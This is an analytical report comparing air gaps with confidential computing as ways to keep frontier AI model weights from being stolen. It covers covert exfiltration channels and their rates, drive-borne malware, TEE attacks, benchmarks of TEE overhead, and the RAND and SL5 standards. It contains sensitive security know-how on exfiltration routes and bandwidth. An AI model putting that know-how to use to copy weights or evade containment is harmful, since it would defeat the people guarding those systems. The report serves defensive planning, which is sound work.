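These rates sometimes differ between published comparisons. For radio waves from a USB connection, Choi and colleagues give 160 to 640 bits per second, while *xLED* (2017) gives 4,800. The difference hardly matters for weights, since stealing them would take 53 years even at the higher rate.

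Even if the thief could compress the model to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues did with a much smaller one, sending it through one hard-drive light would still take nine years. Using a thousand servers at once, with their lights at full speed, he could send the uncompressed weights in 23 days. But an ordinary video camera records far too few frames per second to follow lights that change this quickly. He would need fast light sensors with a view of every server, and someone able to install these in a server room would have easier ways to steal the weights.

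Even the slow phone-charging method could send an encryption key during a lunch break, but the key would help someone steal the weights only if an encrypted copy of them exists outside the air gap.

### Where a remote attacker would get a receiver

These methods need a receiver, but an attacker may not have to smuggle one in, because some of them use devices that employees bring in themselves. Choi and colleagues' Android app needs no special privileges on the phone, the magnetic method uses a phone's compass sensor, and *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch. *SATAn* (2022), which used radio waves from a hard-drive cable, suggests a hidden receiver or a visitor with a suitable laptop.

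An attacker could therefore remain remote by infecting both the isolated computer and an employee's phone. The phone would still have to come close enough to the computer to receive the data, then pass it on once back online. Keeping personal electronics out of the room is an inexpensive way to block this route.

Nobody has publicly documented a real attack that used such a channel. In 2021, ESET knew of alleged sightings but of no case that researchers had analysed and disclosed. The more recent GoldenJackal and North Korean tools also rely on USB drives. An attacker who has already used a drive to get in has little reason to build a radio link that is millions of times slower.

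### How much a drive can carry out

Storage devices that leave the site therefore matter more for model weights than the site's emissions. Suppose malware can hide ten gigabytes on each departing drive. Carrying out the one-terabyte model would take 100 trips, or 15 if the thief first compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter. With one trip each working day, the compressed copy would be outside within three weeks.

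This estimate assumes that nobody checks the drives, that the malware can read the weights and split them into parts, and that the drives return to a computer the attacker controls. The operator can prevent that last step by using separate drives for each direction. A drive that brings in an update never leaves, and a drive that takes out results starts empty and has a small capacity. Staff can then compare the amount of data on it with the results they meant to export.

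AI work makes this discipline harder to maintain. A developer may have to bring in many terabytes of training data, and a drive that can hold that much data can also hold the finished model when it leaves. Serving a model on an isolated network requires much smaller imports, and text results take up little space.

### Updates, maintenance and forgotten connections

Operators carry in updates and data on drives and may also let a technician connect a maintenance laptop. Like a USB drive, the laptop can bring in malware and take out files, but it also has its own processor and radio.

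Attackers can compromise even a transfer device made for security. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed to move files between machines in sensitive environments. Attackers inserted code into the drive's access software, designed to steal confidential files from the protected part of the drive and spread to other drives of the same type. Employees who used only the approved drives, as the rules required, would still have helped spread the malware.

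*Mind The Gap* (2024) also lists contaminated software as a way into isolated networks, citing the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders added malicious code to a company's legitimate updates. Scanning a drive for known malware would probably not detect such an update. The operator has to examine the software itself or trust its supplier, as with poisoned updates that pass attestation in a TEE.

Operators can avoid some of this risk by updating less often, but that leaves old flaws open and makes their computers easy targets. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcut files that Microsoft had fixed over ten years. More than three quarters of the tool sets used malicious shortcuts or Windows' automatic start of programs on a drive. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns in the company's announcement of the study that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on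 outdated systems or poor employee habits".

The 17 tool sets all targeted Windows, but AI servers generally run Linux, so an attacker would have to write new tools for them. Operation Highland shows that a well-resourced group can do this without great difficulty. Sygnia found nine altered versions of the Linux component that checks passwords. Some accepted the attackers' own secret password, and some also recorded legitimate users' passwords.

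Isolation also slowed the repair in that case. Most machines in the protected segment could not download clean software, and they ran several versions of Linux, so the defenders had to find matching replacements for each one. A mistake could have locked the administrators out of systems the organisation depended on, so Sygnia built a test laboratory before changing anything. The Hacker News (2026) adds that resetting passwords did little good while the attackers controlled the component that checked them.

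Forgotten connections are a simpler problem. A cable installed for a test, or a server with a second network card, can end a network's isolation without anyone noticing, so operators have to check regularly that the gap still exists. The segment in Operation Highland was supposed to have no internet connection throughout the years when intruders were taking data from it.

People who trust an air gap may also leave the data behind it unencrypted, so malware that arrives on a drive can read it without a key.

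### Why the two records cannot be compared by counting

The record of air-gap breaches leaves out an unknown number of cases, including any successful theft that left no traces. Security companies find much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers don't send such reports, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. Several of the tool sets were in use for years before anyone exposed them.

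Three of the 17 tool sets are known only from Vault 7, a leak of documents that WikiLeaks attributed to the CIA. According to the documents, the tools were in use between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a sample of them. The public also learned of Japan's infected drives from leaked documents, more than a year after the army discovered the infection.

Failed attempts to breach air gaps are just as hard to count. An operator who finds malware on a drive before it is connected to a classified network has little reason to announce it, and nobody publishes how many air-gapped networks exist. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate how often air gaps work. Air gaps around frontier models are an even smaller sample, because most developers serve their models over the internet.

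Research on TEEs has the opposite bias. Anyone can buy a server with the same processor as the one in a data centre, attack it without asking permission and publish the result. Researchers gain recognition for successful attacks, so a long list of published flaws partly reflects how many people have looked for them. The covert-channel experiments are more like this research than like the recorded breaches, because Guri and others also used ordinary equipment that they could buy.

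The many published attacks on AMD and Intel processors, set beside a handful of known air-gap breaches, therefore don't show that air gaps are safer. The TEE attacks are proven methods with no known victims, whereas the air-gap cases are mostly real breaches in which the losses remain unknown. The cases do support a narrower comparison of methods. A state can get code across an air gap and can probably bring small files back, but no one is publicly known to have extracted data on the scale of a frontier model. An attacker who controls a TEE's host could use one of several published methods to read its memory or to forge a report that could obtain the key, and the host already has a network connection for sending the data out.

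Once a TEE flaw is published, manufacturers can often fix it for all their customers, but an air gap fails at a particular site, and the people there may keep the details to themselves. According to Cluley, Japan's army did not disclose its infection even though counterfeit drives with the same malware were still on sale online. *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) reports that the government began preparing a survey of local authorities' USB drives only in July 2026, some 17 months after the discovery.

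## Deployed systems and their measured cost

Confidential computing slows servers, and researchers can measure the slowdown by running the same model with the protection on and off. An air gap doesn't slow the servers, but it restricts who can use the model and how staff maintain it.

### Speed with the protection on and off

*Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on H100s rented in Microsoft's cloud. The confidential machine produced 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. The study also tested Intel processors without a GPU. With TDX, a single processor lost about 5% to 11%, and two processors together lost 12% to 24% because the data passing between them also had to be encrypted. For small batches, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processors.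 Intel supplied hardware for the study.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. With 100 requests in progress, Mistral-7B completed 1.32 requests per second with confidential computing and 1.54 without it, a loss of 14%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B levelled off at 0.84 instead of 1.01, a loss of 17%. At 32 simultaneous requests, the confidential server was already full while the ordinary one still had room, so the typical wait for the first token was 21 seconds instead of three.

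Wang and colleagues also sent requests at a fixed rate and found that the average wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. The servers were badly overloaded, so these figures are a poor guide to normal service. Mistral received ten requests per second, several times more than it could complete, and users waited an average of 280 seconds even without the protection. The paper reports accompanying throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides by the lower, confidential throughput. Relative to throughput without the protection, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The higher percentages are how much extra capacity an operator would need to make up for the loss.

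On the newer Blackwell GPUs, the slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s for the company Confidential.ai. A single GPU lost more than a third of its throughput with standard software and almost none with modified software. NVIDIA tested its B300 with similar modifications and advertises up to 98% of normal speed. Its 14 throughput results range from 92.5% to 99% and average 96%. The results table omits the wait for the first token.

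| Study | Hardware | Model | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B | Various | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 100 | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40–50 | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | 34–39% |
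| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, modified software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

The two H100 studies used models of similar size, but their measured overheads differ by a factor of two or more. Wang and colleagues did not record where their server spent its time, so they cannot explain the gap, but the B200 results make software a likely cause. The GPU studies also compared one virtual machine with another, so their figures leave out the overhead of the virtual machine itself. An operator who would otherwise run the model directly on the server would add that overhead, which was 2% to 5% on ETH Zurich's Intel processors.

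Even the worst of these losses is small compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts that slowdown at between 100 and 10,000 times.

### Where the time goes

The GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode because it works on readable weights in its own memory. Asad and Grunseid traced the delays to the encrypted links around it. A language model adds one token to every answer in the batch at each step, and a step involves three kinds of traffic:

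1. The CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs, known as kernel launches. Encrypting the command channel raised the cost of each launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds.
2. If the model occupies several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over encrypted NVLink.
3. The GPU returns the chosen tokens to the CPU through the staging buffer. Normally it starts the next step in the meantime, but in confidential mode the serving program waits for the copy to finish and the GPU sits idle.

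Most of the delay from launches and copies is the same however many users share the step. If a step normally takes time $t$ and the protection adds a fixed delay $f$, the share of throughput lost is

$$\frac{f}{t+f}$$

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight, the step time $t$ was 4.51 milliseconds and the added delay $f$ was 2.28 milliseconds, which reduced throughput by 34%. Larger batches lose a smaller share because their steps take longer. If a larger batch took 20 milliseconds per step, the same delay would reduce throughput by only 10%.

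Researchers disagree about what causes the fixed delay in vLLM, the serving program in that test. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to about 185 launches per step. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of B300 and RTX Pro 6000 servers, attributes it to the copies instead. According to a summary published by Phala, a confidential-computing company, 1,138 slow copy calls account for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in one test. The models and machines differed, so both explanations could be right. Both studies rule out the encryption arithmetic as the main cause and trace the delay to the number of separate calls.

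Programmers can therefore recover most of the loss by making fewer calls or by not waiting for them. Asad and Grunseid ran an artificial test with 181 launches per step. When the launches were sent one at a time, they took 2.6 milliseconds without the protection and 6.4 with it. When the GPU replayed them as one recorded sequence, they took 2.50 milliseconds without it and 2.59 with it. Moving slow copies to a separate worker program cut the time per token in one test from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that a similar change recovered up to 92% of the lost performance.

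Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the transfer rate between B200s by 11% to 18% and roughly quadrupled the delay of small messages. For one operation in which all GPUs combine their results, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss, but their measured rates of 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it give a loss of 16%.

Confidential computing reduces throughput most when prompts are long and answers are short, because GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens and between 1% and 5% when it wrote 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for long answers to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results.

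Encryption also makes loading a model slower. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from CPU to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. If eight B200s loaded equal parts of a one-terabyte model at the same time, the transfer would take 12 to 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. An operator who loads a model once and serves it for weeks would barely notice the delay, but it would recur each time an operator switched models. These times exclude attestation and starting the virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

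The protection used 700 megabytes of memory per GPU and no additional power. It also disables the tools engineers normally use to see what a GPU is doing, which makes a slow server harder to diagnose.

Asad and Grunseid expect the planned hardware encryption of the CPU-GPU link to reduce the overhead of confidential computing, as does Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services.

### Training across many GPUs

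Training needs far more communication than serving. In the most common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. After each step, the GPUs combine their gradients, which are used to correct the weights. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) focuses on this exchange because it happens more often and moves more data than the transfers from the CPU that earlier studies examined.

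Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s, splitting each model across the GPUs. Each training step took 11% to 13% longer with confidential computing on, and 24% longer with FP8, a compact number format meant to speed up training. Encrypted traffic between the GPUs accounted for all of the difference. A 90-day training run would take 10 to 12 days longer at the 11% to 13% rates.

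Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers, but Asad and Grunseid measured only one server. Data going to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of three gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without the protection. The gradients of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once would take two seconds at the higher speed and 27 at the lower one, longer than a whole training step in the B200 test. Operators can send less data or use several links at once, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that the eight-GPU figures understate how much confidential computing slows training at full scale.

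NVIDIA claims that its 72-GPU Rubin rack runs almost as fast with encryption as without it. That would help with models that fit in a rack, but a large training run would still have to send data between racks.

### What an air gap costs

An air gap needs no encrypted links inside the site, so it doesn't slow the GPUs. The main burdens are extra work for staff and lost access for users. Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud in customers' own buildings, and one edition runs without any connection to Google. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the preparations. Google surveys the site's space, power and cooling, and a supplier ships the racks. Staff download the software on a connected computer, carry it in on a portable drive and check that its hash matches the original. They also have to bring in the manuals.

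The documentation does not give the cost of this work. In a separate post, Google Cloud says isolation slows software development because the hardware is complex, procurement takes a long time and access to current tools is limited. Google sells products for such sites, so it has an interest in describing these difficulties, but an AI developer could plausibly face them. Its engineers would lose access to online code libraries and outside cloud services. Specialists would have to travel to the site to repair faults. Each isolated site would also need enough GPUs for its busiest hour, because it could not send requests elsewhere.

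Which is cheaper, confidential computing or an air gap, depends on whether the model has outside users. If confidential computing reduces throughput by 3%, a service that needs 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more, and at 17% it would need about 205 more. There is no comparable figure for an air gap around a public chatbot, because the gap would end the service. For weights that nobody outside needs to use, such as backups or an unreleased model, an air gap only adds work on site.

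### Services that protect users or model owners

In a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, 18% had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it (cited by Forough and colleagues). The poll covered all uses, so it does not show how many use it to protect model weights.

The systems below differ in what they are meant to protect and in how much outsiders can confirm.

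| System | Meant to protect | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | Users' messages | In use for WhatsApp | Outside review, then a formal analysis that found a flaw |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs | Users' requests | Announced | NVIDIA's statements |
| SpaceXAI models on Dell servers | Weights and customers' data | Presented by NVIDIA as a customer case | NVIDIA's statements |
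| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Weights and prompts | Open to orders, with newer versions in preview in April 2026 | Google's documentation |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Customers' data, with confidential computing supported | Generally available since August 2025 | Google's statements and press reports |

Apple and Meta use confidential computing to convince users that they cannot read users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. NVIDIA has announced that the service will expand to its GPUs in Google's cloud, and promises that not even the system's builders will be able to see users' chats. Meta's system was still vulnerable to the attested TLS relay attack in September 2026.

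Such a service does not necessarily protect the model. A company could keep an unencrypted copy of the weights in its ordinary storage without weakening any user's privacy.

A model owner who installs weights on a customer's machines must let the customer use the model without being able to copy it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the owner sets the conditions for releasing the key to the weights, and a separate authority enforces them. The customer decides which data go in, where the answers go and what the system logs. The server operator must keep the machines working but never receives readable weights. For sensitive uses, NVIDIA suggests that the parties may also want source-code reviews or independent audits.

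NVIDIA also offers a version for containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. This version uses open-source components, so outsiders can inspect more of it than of the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA names two companies that use its technology to protect their weights: Deepgram, which makes voice models, and the AI developer SpaceXAI, whose models run on Dell servers. NVIDIA reports no outside test of either system, and the published benchmarks measure speed without testing security.

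### Gemini at customers' sites

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a leading commercial model running outside its developer's data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) distinguishes a connected edition, which runs on the customer's own hardware, from an air-gapped edition, which runs on hardware Google supplies.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the connected edition protects both the weights and the prompts while they are in use. The model runs in confidential virtual machines on a Dell server with Intel processors and eight H200 GPUs. Google Cloud requires customers to register the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician installs the software. The server must stay in constant contact with Google so that Google can keep checking its attestation, and the virtual machines shut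 down after 30 minutes without contact.

These rules make it harder to move the model to an unapproved machine, but they also allow a fault at the customer's internet provider to stop the service. The customer still physically possesses the server, and its Intel processors and DDR5 memory are of the general type that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked. The documentation lists only one model for this edition, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. Google does not say whether the risk of theft influenced that choice.

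The air-gapped edition of Google Distributed Cloud comes closest to using both defences together. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that it offers Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the platform supports confidential computing on its processors and GPUs. This support does not guarantee that every installation has the protection turned on. Early customers of the platform included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

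In this product, the air gap keeps the customer's data on site, while confidential computing is meant to hide Google's weights from the customer's administrators. Both obstruct a remote thief, but Google depends on the customer to maintain the gap and cannot monitor the machine from outside. The 30-minute shutdown cannot work on an air-gapped machine either. Google's overview of the edition does not explain how attestation works without a connection. The operator would have to run the verifier and the key service on site and bring in new lists of approved firmware and revoked chips by hand, so a server could keep accepting a revoked chip until the next list arrived.

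A third product shows how loosely companies use the term "air-gapped". Cirrascale, a cloud company, sells Gemini for both connected and fully air-gapped sites. According to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's version is a disconnected Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. This hardware closely resembles that of Google's connected edition, which stops working after half an hour offline. Sambi, however, describes Google's air-gapped edition as running on Google's own equipment. A buyer who needs a strict air gap should therefore ask whether the server can start and keep running without a connection.

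### What laboratories do with their own weights

A laboratory may sell customers a protected model without guarding its own copies the same way. Anthropic has disclosed more than most laboratories about its internal protections, including preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth and two-party control over access to weights. Its paper with Pattern Labs describes a design for inference only, so it does not establish that Anthropic runs all its models in TEEs.

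NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a product aimed at these laboratories, on 21 October 2026, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets a developer run sensitive models on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre and control the whole server instead of a virtual machine on it. NVIDIA says this shuts out the owner of the infrastructure, but the developer must still trust its own host software and administrators.

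This mode is a weaker defence against remote theft than a confidential virtual machine. It should prevent a dishonest data-centre employee from reading the weights, but an intruder who takes over the developer's host software, or steals a login from one of the developer's administrators, is already inside the part of the system that the mode trusts. Developers who choose it for its simplicity would give up protection from a hostile host, which is what makes confidential computing a possible replacement for an air gap.

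A laboratory that uses several kinds of chip may also be unable to put every copy of its weights in a TEE. Jang notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. According to Jang, Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Even perfect protection on NVIDIA's GPUs would not keep the weights secret if they were readable on another chip.

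## What security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report and a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, who lead the SL5 Task Force, set out how a developer should protect model weights from states. Both call for network isolation and confidential computing together. RAND allows one to replace the other in only one case, which depends on hardware it could not find in 2024. Neither document is binding, and both record expert judgement rather than test results.

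### Who made the judgements

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and four people who had worked at such companies. The others were government security specialists, experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers drafted the security levels, showed them to the experts and revised them over several rounds, looking for compromises where opinions differed.

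The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones provided the most protection. An operator therefore cannot use the list to determine how much protection would remain without one of its measures.

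Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the report. One of its six authors, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs, which later wrote the confidential inference design paper with Anthropic. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, he is now chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in strict standards.

The draft standard has a similar mix of contributors. Philip Reiner, one of its authors, is chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit that describes the project in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. AI developers would have to pay for the controls, which gives them a reason to prefer mild ones. Thiergart and colleagues also thank the chief executive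 of Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services and could gain from strict controls. They note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

### What RAND requires at SL4

The table covers the three highest of RAND's five levels.

| Level | Attackers | Network isolation | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An option for staff who work with the weights | Not on the list |
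| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Separate machines with few connections and a hardware cap on output | Yes, "when available" |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete isolation, or SL4's isolation around purpose-built devices | As at SL4, or built into the purpose-built devices |

At SL4, the operator must keep the weights on dedicated machines. Every connection to the outside must pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. A model can still answer requests from outside, so this is not a strict air gap. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements.

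RAND asks for confidential computing in addition to this isolation, with three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have checked in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's answers.

Current products fail the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not protect against physical attacks, and NVIDIA, Intel and AMD still exclude attacks such as DDRop from their threat models. The condition also matters for remote theft, which forged attestation reports can enable.

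An operator can meet the second condition with a key service inside the TEE. The third is hard to meet with ordinary AI software. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other programs.

RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available," so a developer who cannot buy a suitable TEE can postpone it. RAND makes no such allowance for isolating the weights.

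The experts nevertheless overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Companies have since deployed it commercially. These deployments show that the technology runs at an acceptable speed, but they do not meet RAND's conditions.

### The choice RAND offers at SL5

RAND's summary of SL5 lists only a completely isolated network, but its detailed appendix lets operators choose between two ways of storing the weights.

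**A completely isolated network** has no outside connections. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total across all media may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. This limit would be too high for some models. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter. At that rate, a one-trillion-parameter model would take up 144 gigabytes, and a thief could get it out in just under three months if the reviewers failed to recognise the files.

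Purpose-built devices would hold the weights in a sealed trusted execution environment (TEE) that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND bases the idea on hardware security modules (HSMs), which use secret keys without revealing them. The devices would still need the isolation required at SL4, including the cap on output.

RAND expects developers to train models on the isolated network and run all production models in the devices. A finished model would leave the network only inside such a device. RAND accepts a form of confidential computing instead of a complete air gap only in this case, and considers the devices far more robust than its other approaches.

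The evidence for that confidence is weak. RAND points to the HSMs that guard the most important keys for web certificates, but those keys are tiny, whereas a frontier model fills many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND does not settle how the devices would share weights or how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning. It also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but this US standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

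Today's GPUs with confidential computing are not such devices, because they run general-purpose programs and rely on software rather than hardware to keep those programs from sending out the weights. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that developing suitable hardware and building completely isolated networks could each take five years.

### How the SL5 draft combines the defences

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. It contains 43 controls and supplements a NIST catalogue of security measures that US government agencies use. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

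The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. Their protected network therefore has no publicly accessible systems, and they do not address how to air-gap a public chatbot.

They put several barriers between an outside attacker and the weights:

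1. **The outer network** has no connection to external networks. Data from outside first go to a separate staging area, where software screens them and people review suspicious items. The draft concedes that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
2. **Weight Enclaves** inside that network contain every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including those for training and inference. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code. AI models may write and run their own experiments, but only outside the enclaves.
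3. **A hardware cap** limits the data that can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want it to prevent theft even if every other measure fails, but have not yet set a figure.
4. **The AI chips** protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host.

The enclaves must also have shielded racks that reduce radio signal power by a factor of ten billion, and no wireless devices are allowed in the surrounding rooms. These rules address covert channels such as RAMBO and the phone-based methods.

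Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly. If staff need to move more data than the cap allows, they carry it on encrypted drives. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Moving weights this way also creates a risk, because anyone who steals a drive with an encrypted copy needs only the key to read them.

The draft does not offer confidential computing as a substitute for isolation. It is also limited as evidence on whether one could replace the other, because its air gap is meant to protect research methods, software and model outputs as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage. RAND (2026) extends the earlier RAND framework to algorithmic secrets such as research methods. Some of these secrets are too short for a bandwidth cap to protect, and encrypting the weights does not protect them. A developer might therefore need an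 air gap for its research even if TEEs protected the weights perfectly.

### Why current chips do not meet the draft

In the draft's design, weights arrive at the AI chip still encrypted. The chip blocks the host from accessing the chip's memory before it decrypts the weights. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read them. The host cannot override these rules, even with administrator rights, and the chips authenticate each other without relying on the host.

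Thiergart and colleagues object that memory isolation and code checks in NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on a TEE in the CPU. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, all published after the first version of the draft, strengthen this objection because they break the protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines. The objection may also apply to NVIDIA's Rubin rack, which treats CPUs and GPUs as one security domain.

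The second objection is that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the parts of the chip that compute on readable weights, not just the part that stores its keys. For example, the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

Their third objection is that nothing in current chips stops composition attacks, which leak data through permitted operations. They propose two remedies:

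- The chip's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as in the research design Ascend-CC.
- Developers could combine many steps into one larger GPU program, known as a fused kernel, and verify that neither this program nor any permitted combination of such programs leaks the weights.

The first remedy needs the chip maker's cooperation. A developer could carry out the second alone, but the software would be more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either remedy would work for training or for research into a model's internal workings, where the operations change often.

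Developers cannot add most of these protections to a finished chip, so they have to persuade manufacturers to include them in the design years before delivery. The draft's target is SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it lists whether suitable chips will be available by then as an open question.

### The case for attested hardware with capped output

Some specialists want to protect weights without cutting off the people who use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue for attested hardware, which would let a developer run its model on machines owned by a cloud company or a customer. Redwood Research separately argues for upload limits. With both measures in place, a thief would have to break into a trusted execution environment (TEE) and then wait while the weights passed through a slow connection.

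None of these organisations claims that today's products protect against the strongest states as well as a strict air gap does. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells access to its models over the internet.

In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) explains why developers find the alternative so unattractive. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Many engineers are not US citizens, government clearances take too long, and few staff would agree to move to a remote data centre.

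However, a strict cap on outgoing data can also stop the service. For SL4, RAND suggests, as an example, limiting outgoing data to 5% of the size of the weights per year. The popular service that Brown and colleagues describe, with 100 million daily users, would use up this allowance in about 86 minutes. Compressing the text tenfold would extend this to about 14 hours. An operator might give each of many sites its own allowance, but a thief could then take a different part of the model from each.

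RAND's figure is only a starting point, and RAND calls for more research. Some of its experts thought rate limits could be very useful without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. The calculation suggests the critics are right about popular public services. A strict cap looks much more practical for internal research or a model with few users.

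### The case against relying on complex chips

Thiergart argues that every additional feature gives attackers more to exploit, so developers who want to reach SL5 should make their systems radically simpler, possibly with an air gap. In 2025 Thiergart left open whether a model at that level could serve any users.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, applies similar reasoning to agreements between rival states. It describes how each side could check what the other does with its AI chips. The design does not require both sides to trust any AI chip. Small, simple devices perform the security-critical work, such as comparing results and controlling which information passes. Signing keys and tamper-evident seals are never the only defence, and the preferred plan is to examine the evidence in air-gapped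 rooms.

This is weaker evidence about theft, because a developer chooses its own chips and does not have to convince a rival that they can be trusted. But the principle still applies, because a device that only counts outgoing data is much easier to inspect than a GPU with closed firmware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede part of the sceptics' argument. They distinguish mistakes in an operator's own design from "systemic risks" in the components it buys, such as a processor flaw or malicious code planted at the manufacturer. Careful design does not remove a flaw in a purchased component. An operator can install fixes once a flaw becomes known and, at SL5, employ specialists to search for others, but an attacker who finds a flaw first still has the advantage.

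The strongest answer to the sceptics is that an air-gapped system still contains the same complicated chips and software. Attackers have fewer ways to reach them, but can still do so through a malicious update. The sceptics' own proposals reflect this problem. Thiergart wants simpler systems, but the draft standard calls for manufacturers to add security functions to their chips. These proposals are compatible only if the added functions are small enough for outsiders to check, and NVIDIA's closed firmware prevents such checks.

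### Choosing by attacker

RAND matches the defence to the attacker. At SL3, staff can work with the weights through an interface approved by security reviewers, in an environment with capped output or on an isolated network. RAND therefore accepts software controls as an alternative to isolation against criminals, and does not require a TEE. Thiergart and colleagues also apply their strictest rules only to models a developer considers dangerous enough, and let lower-risk models run outside the enclaves.

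This approach makes sense partly because few companies could justify the cost of an SL5 facility for every model. It also suits the stage the industry had reached in May 2025, when Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers had roughly completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3. A developer at that stage would gain more from controlling who can copy its weights than from debating how to withstand a top-priority state operation.

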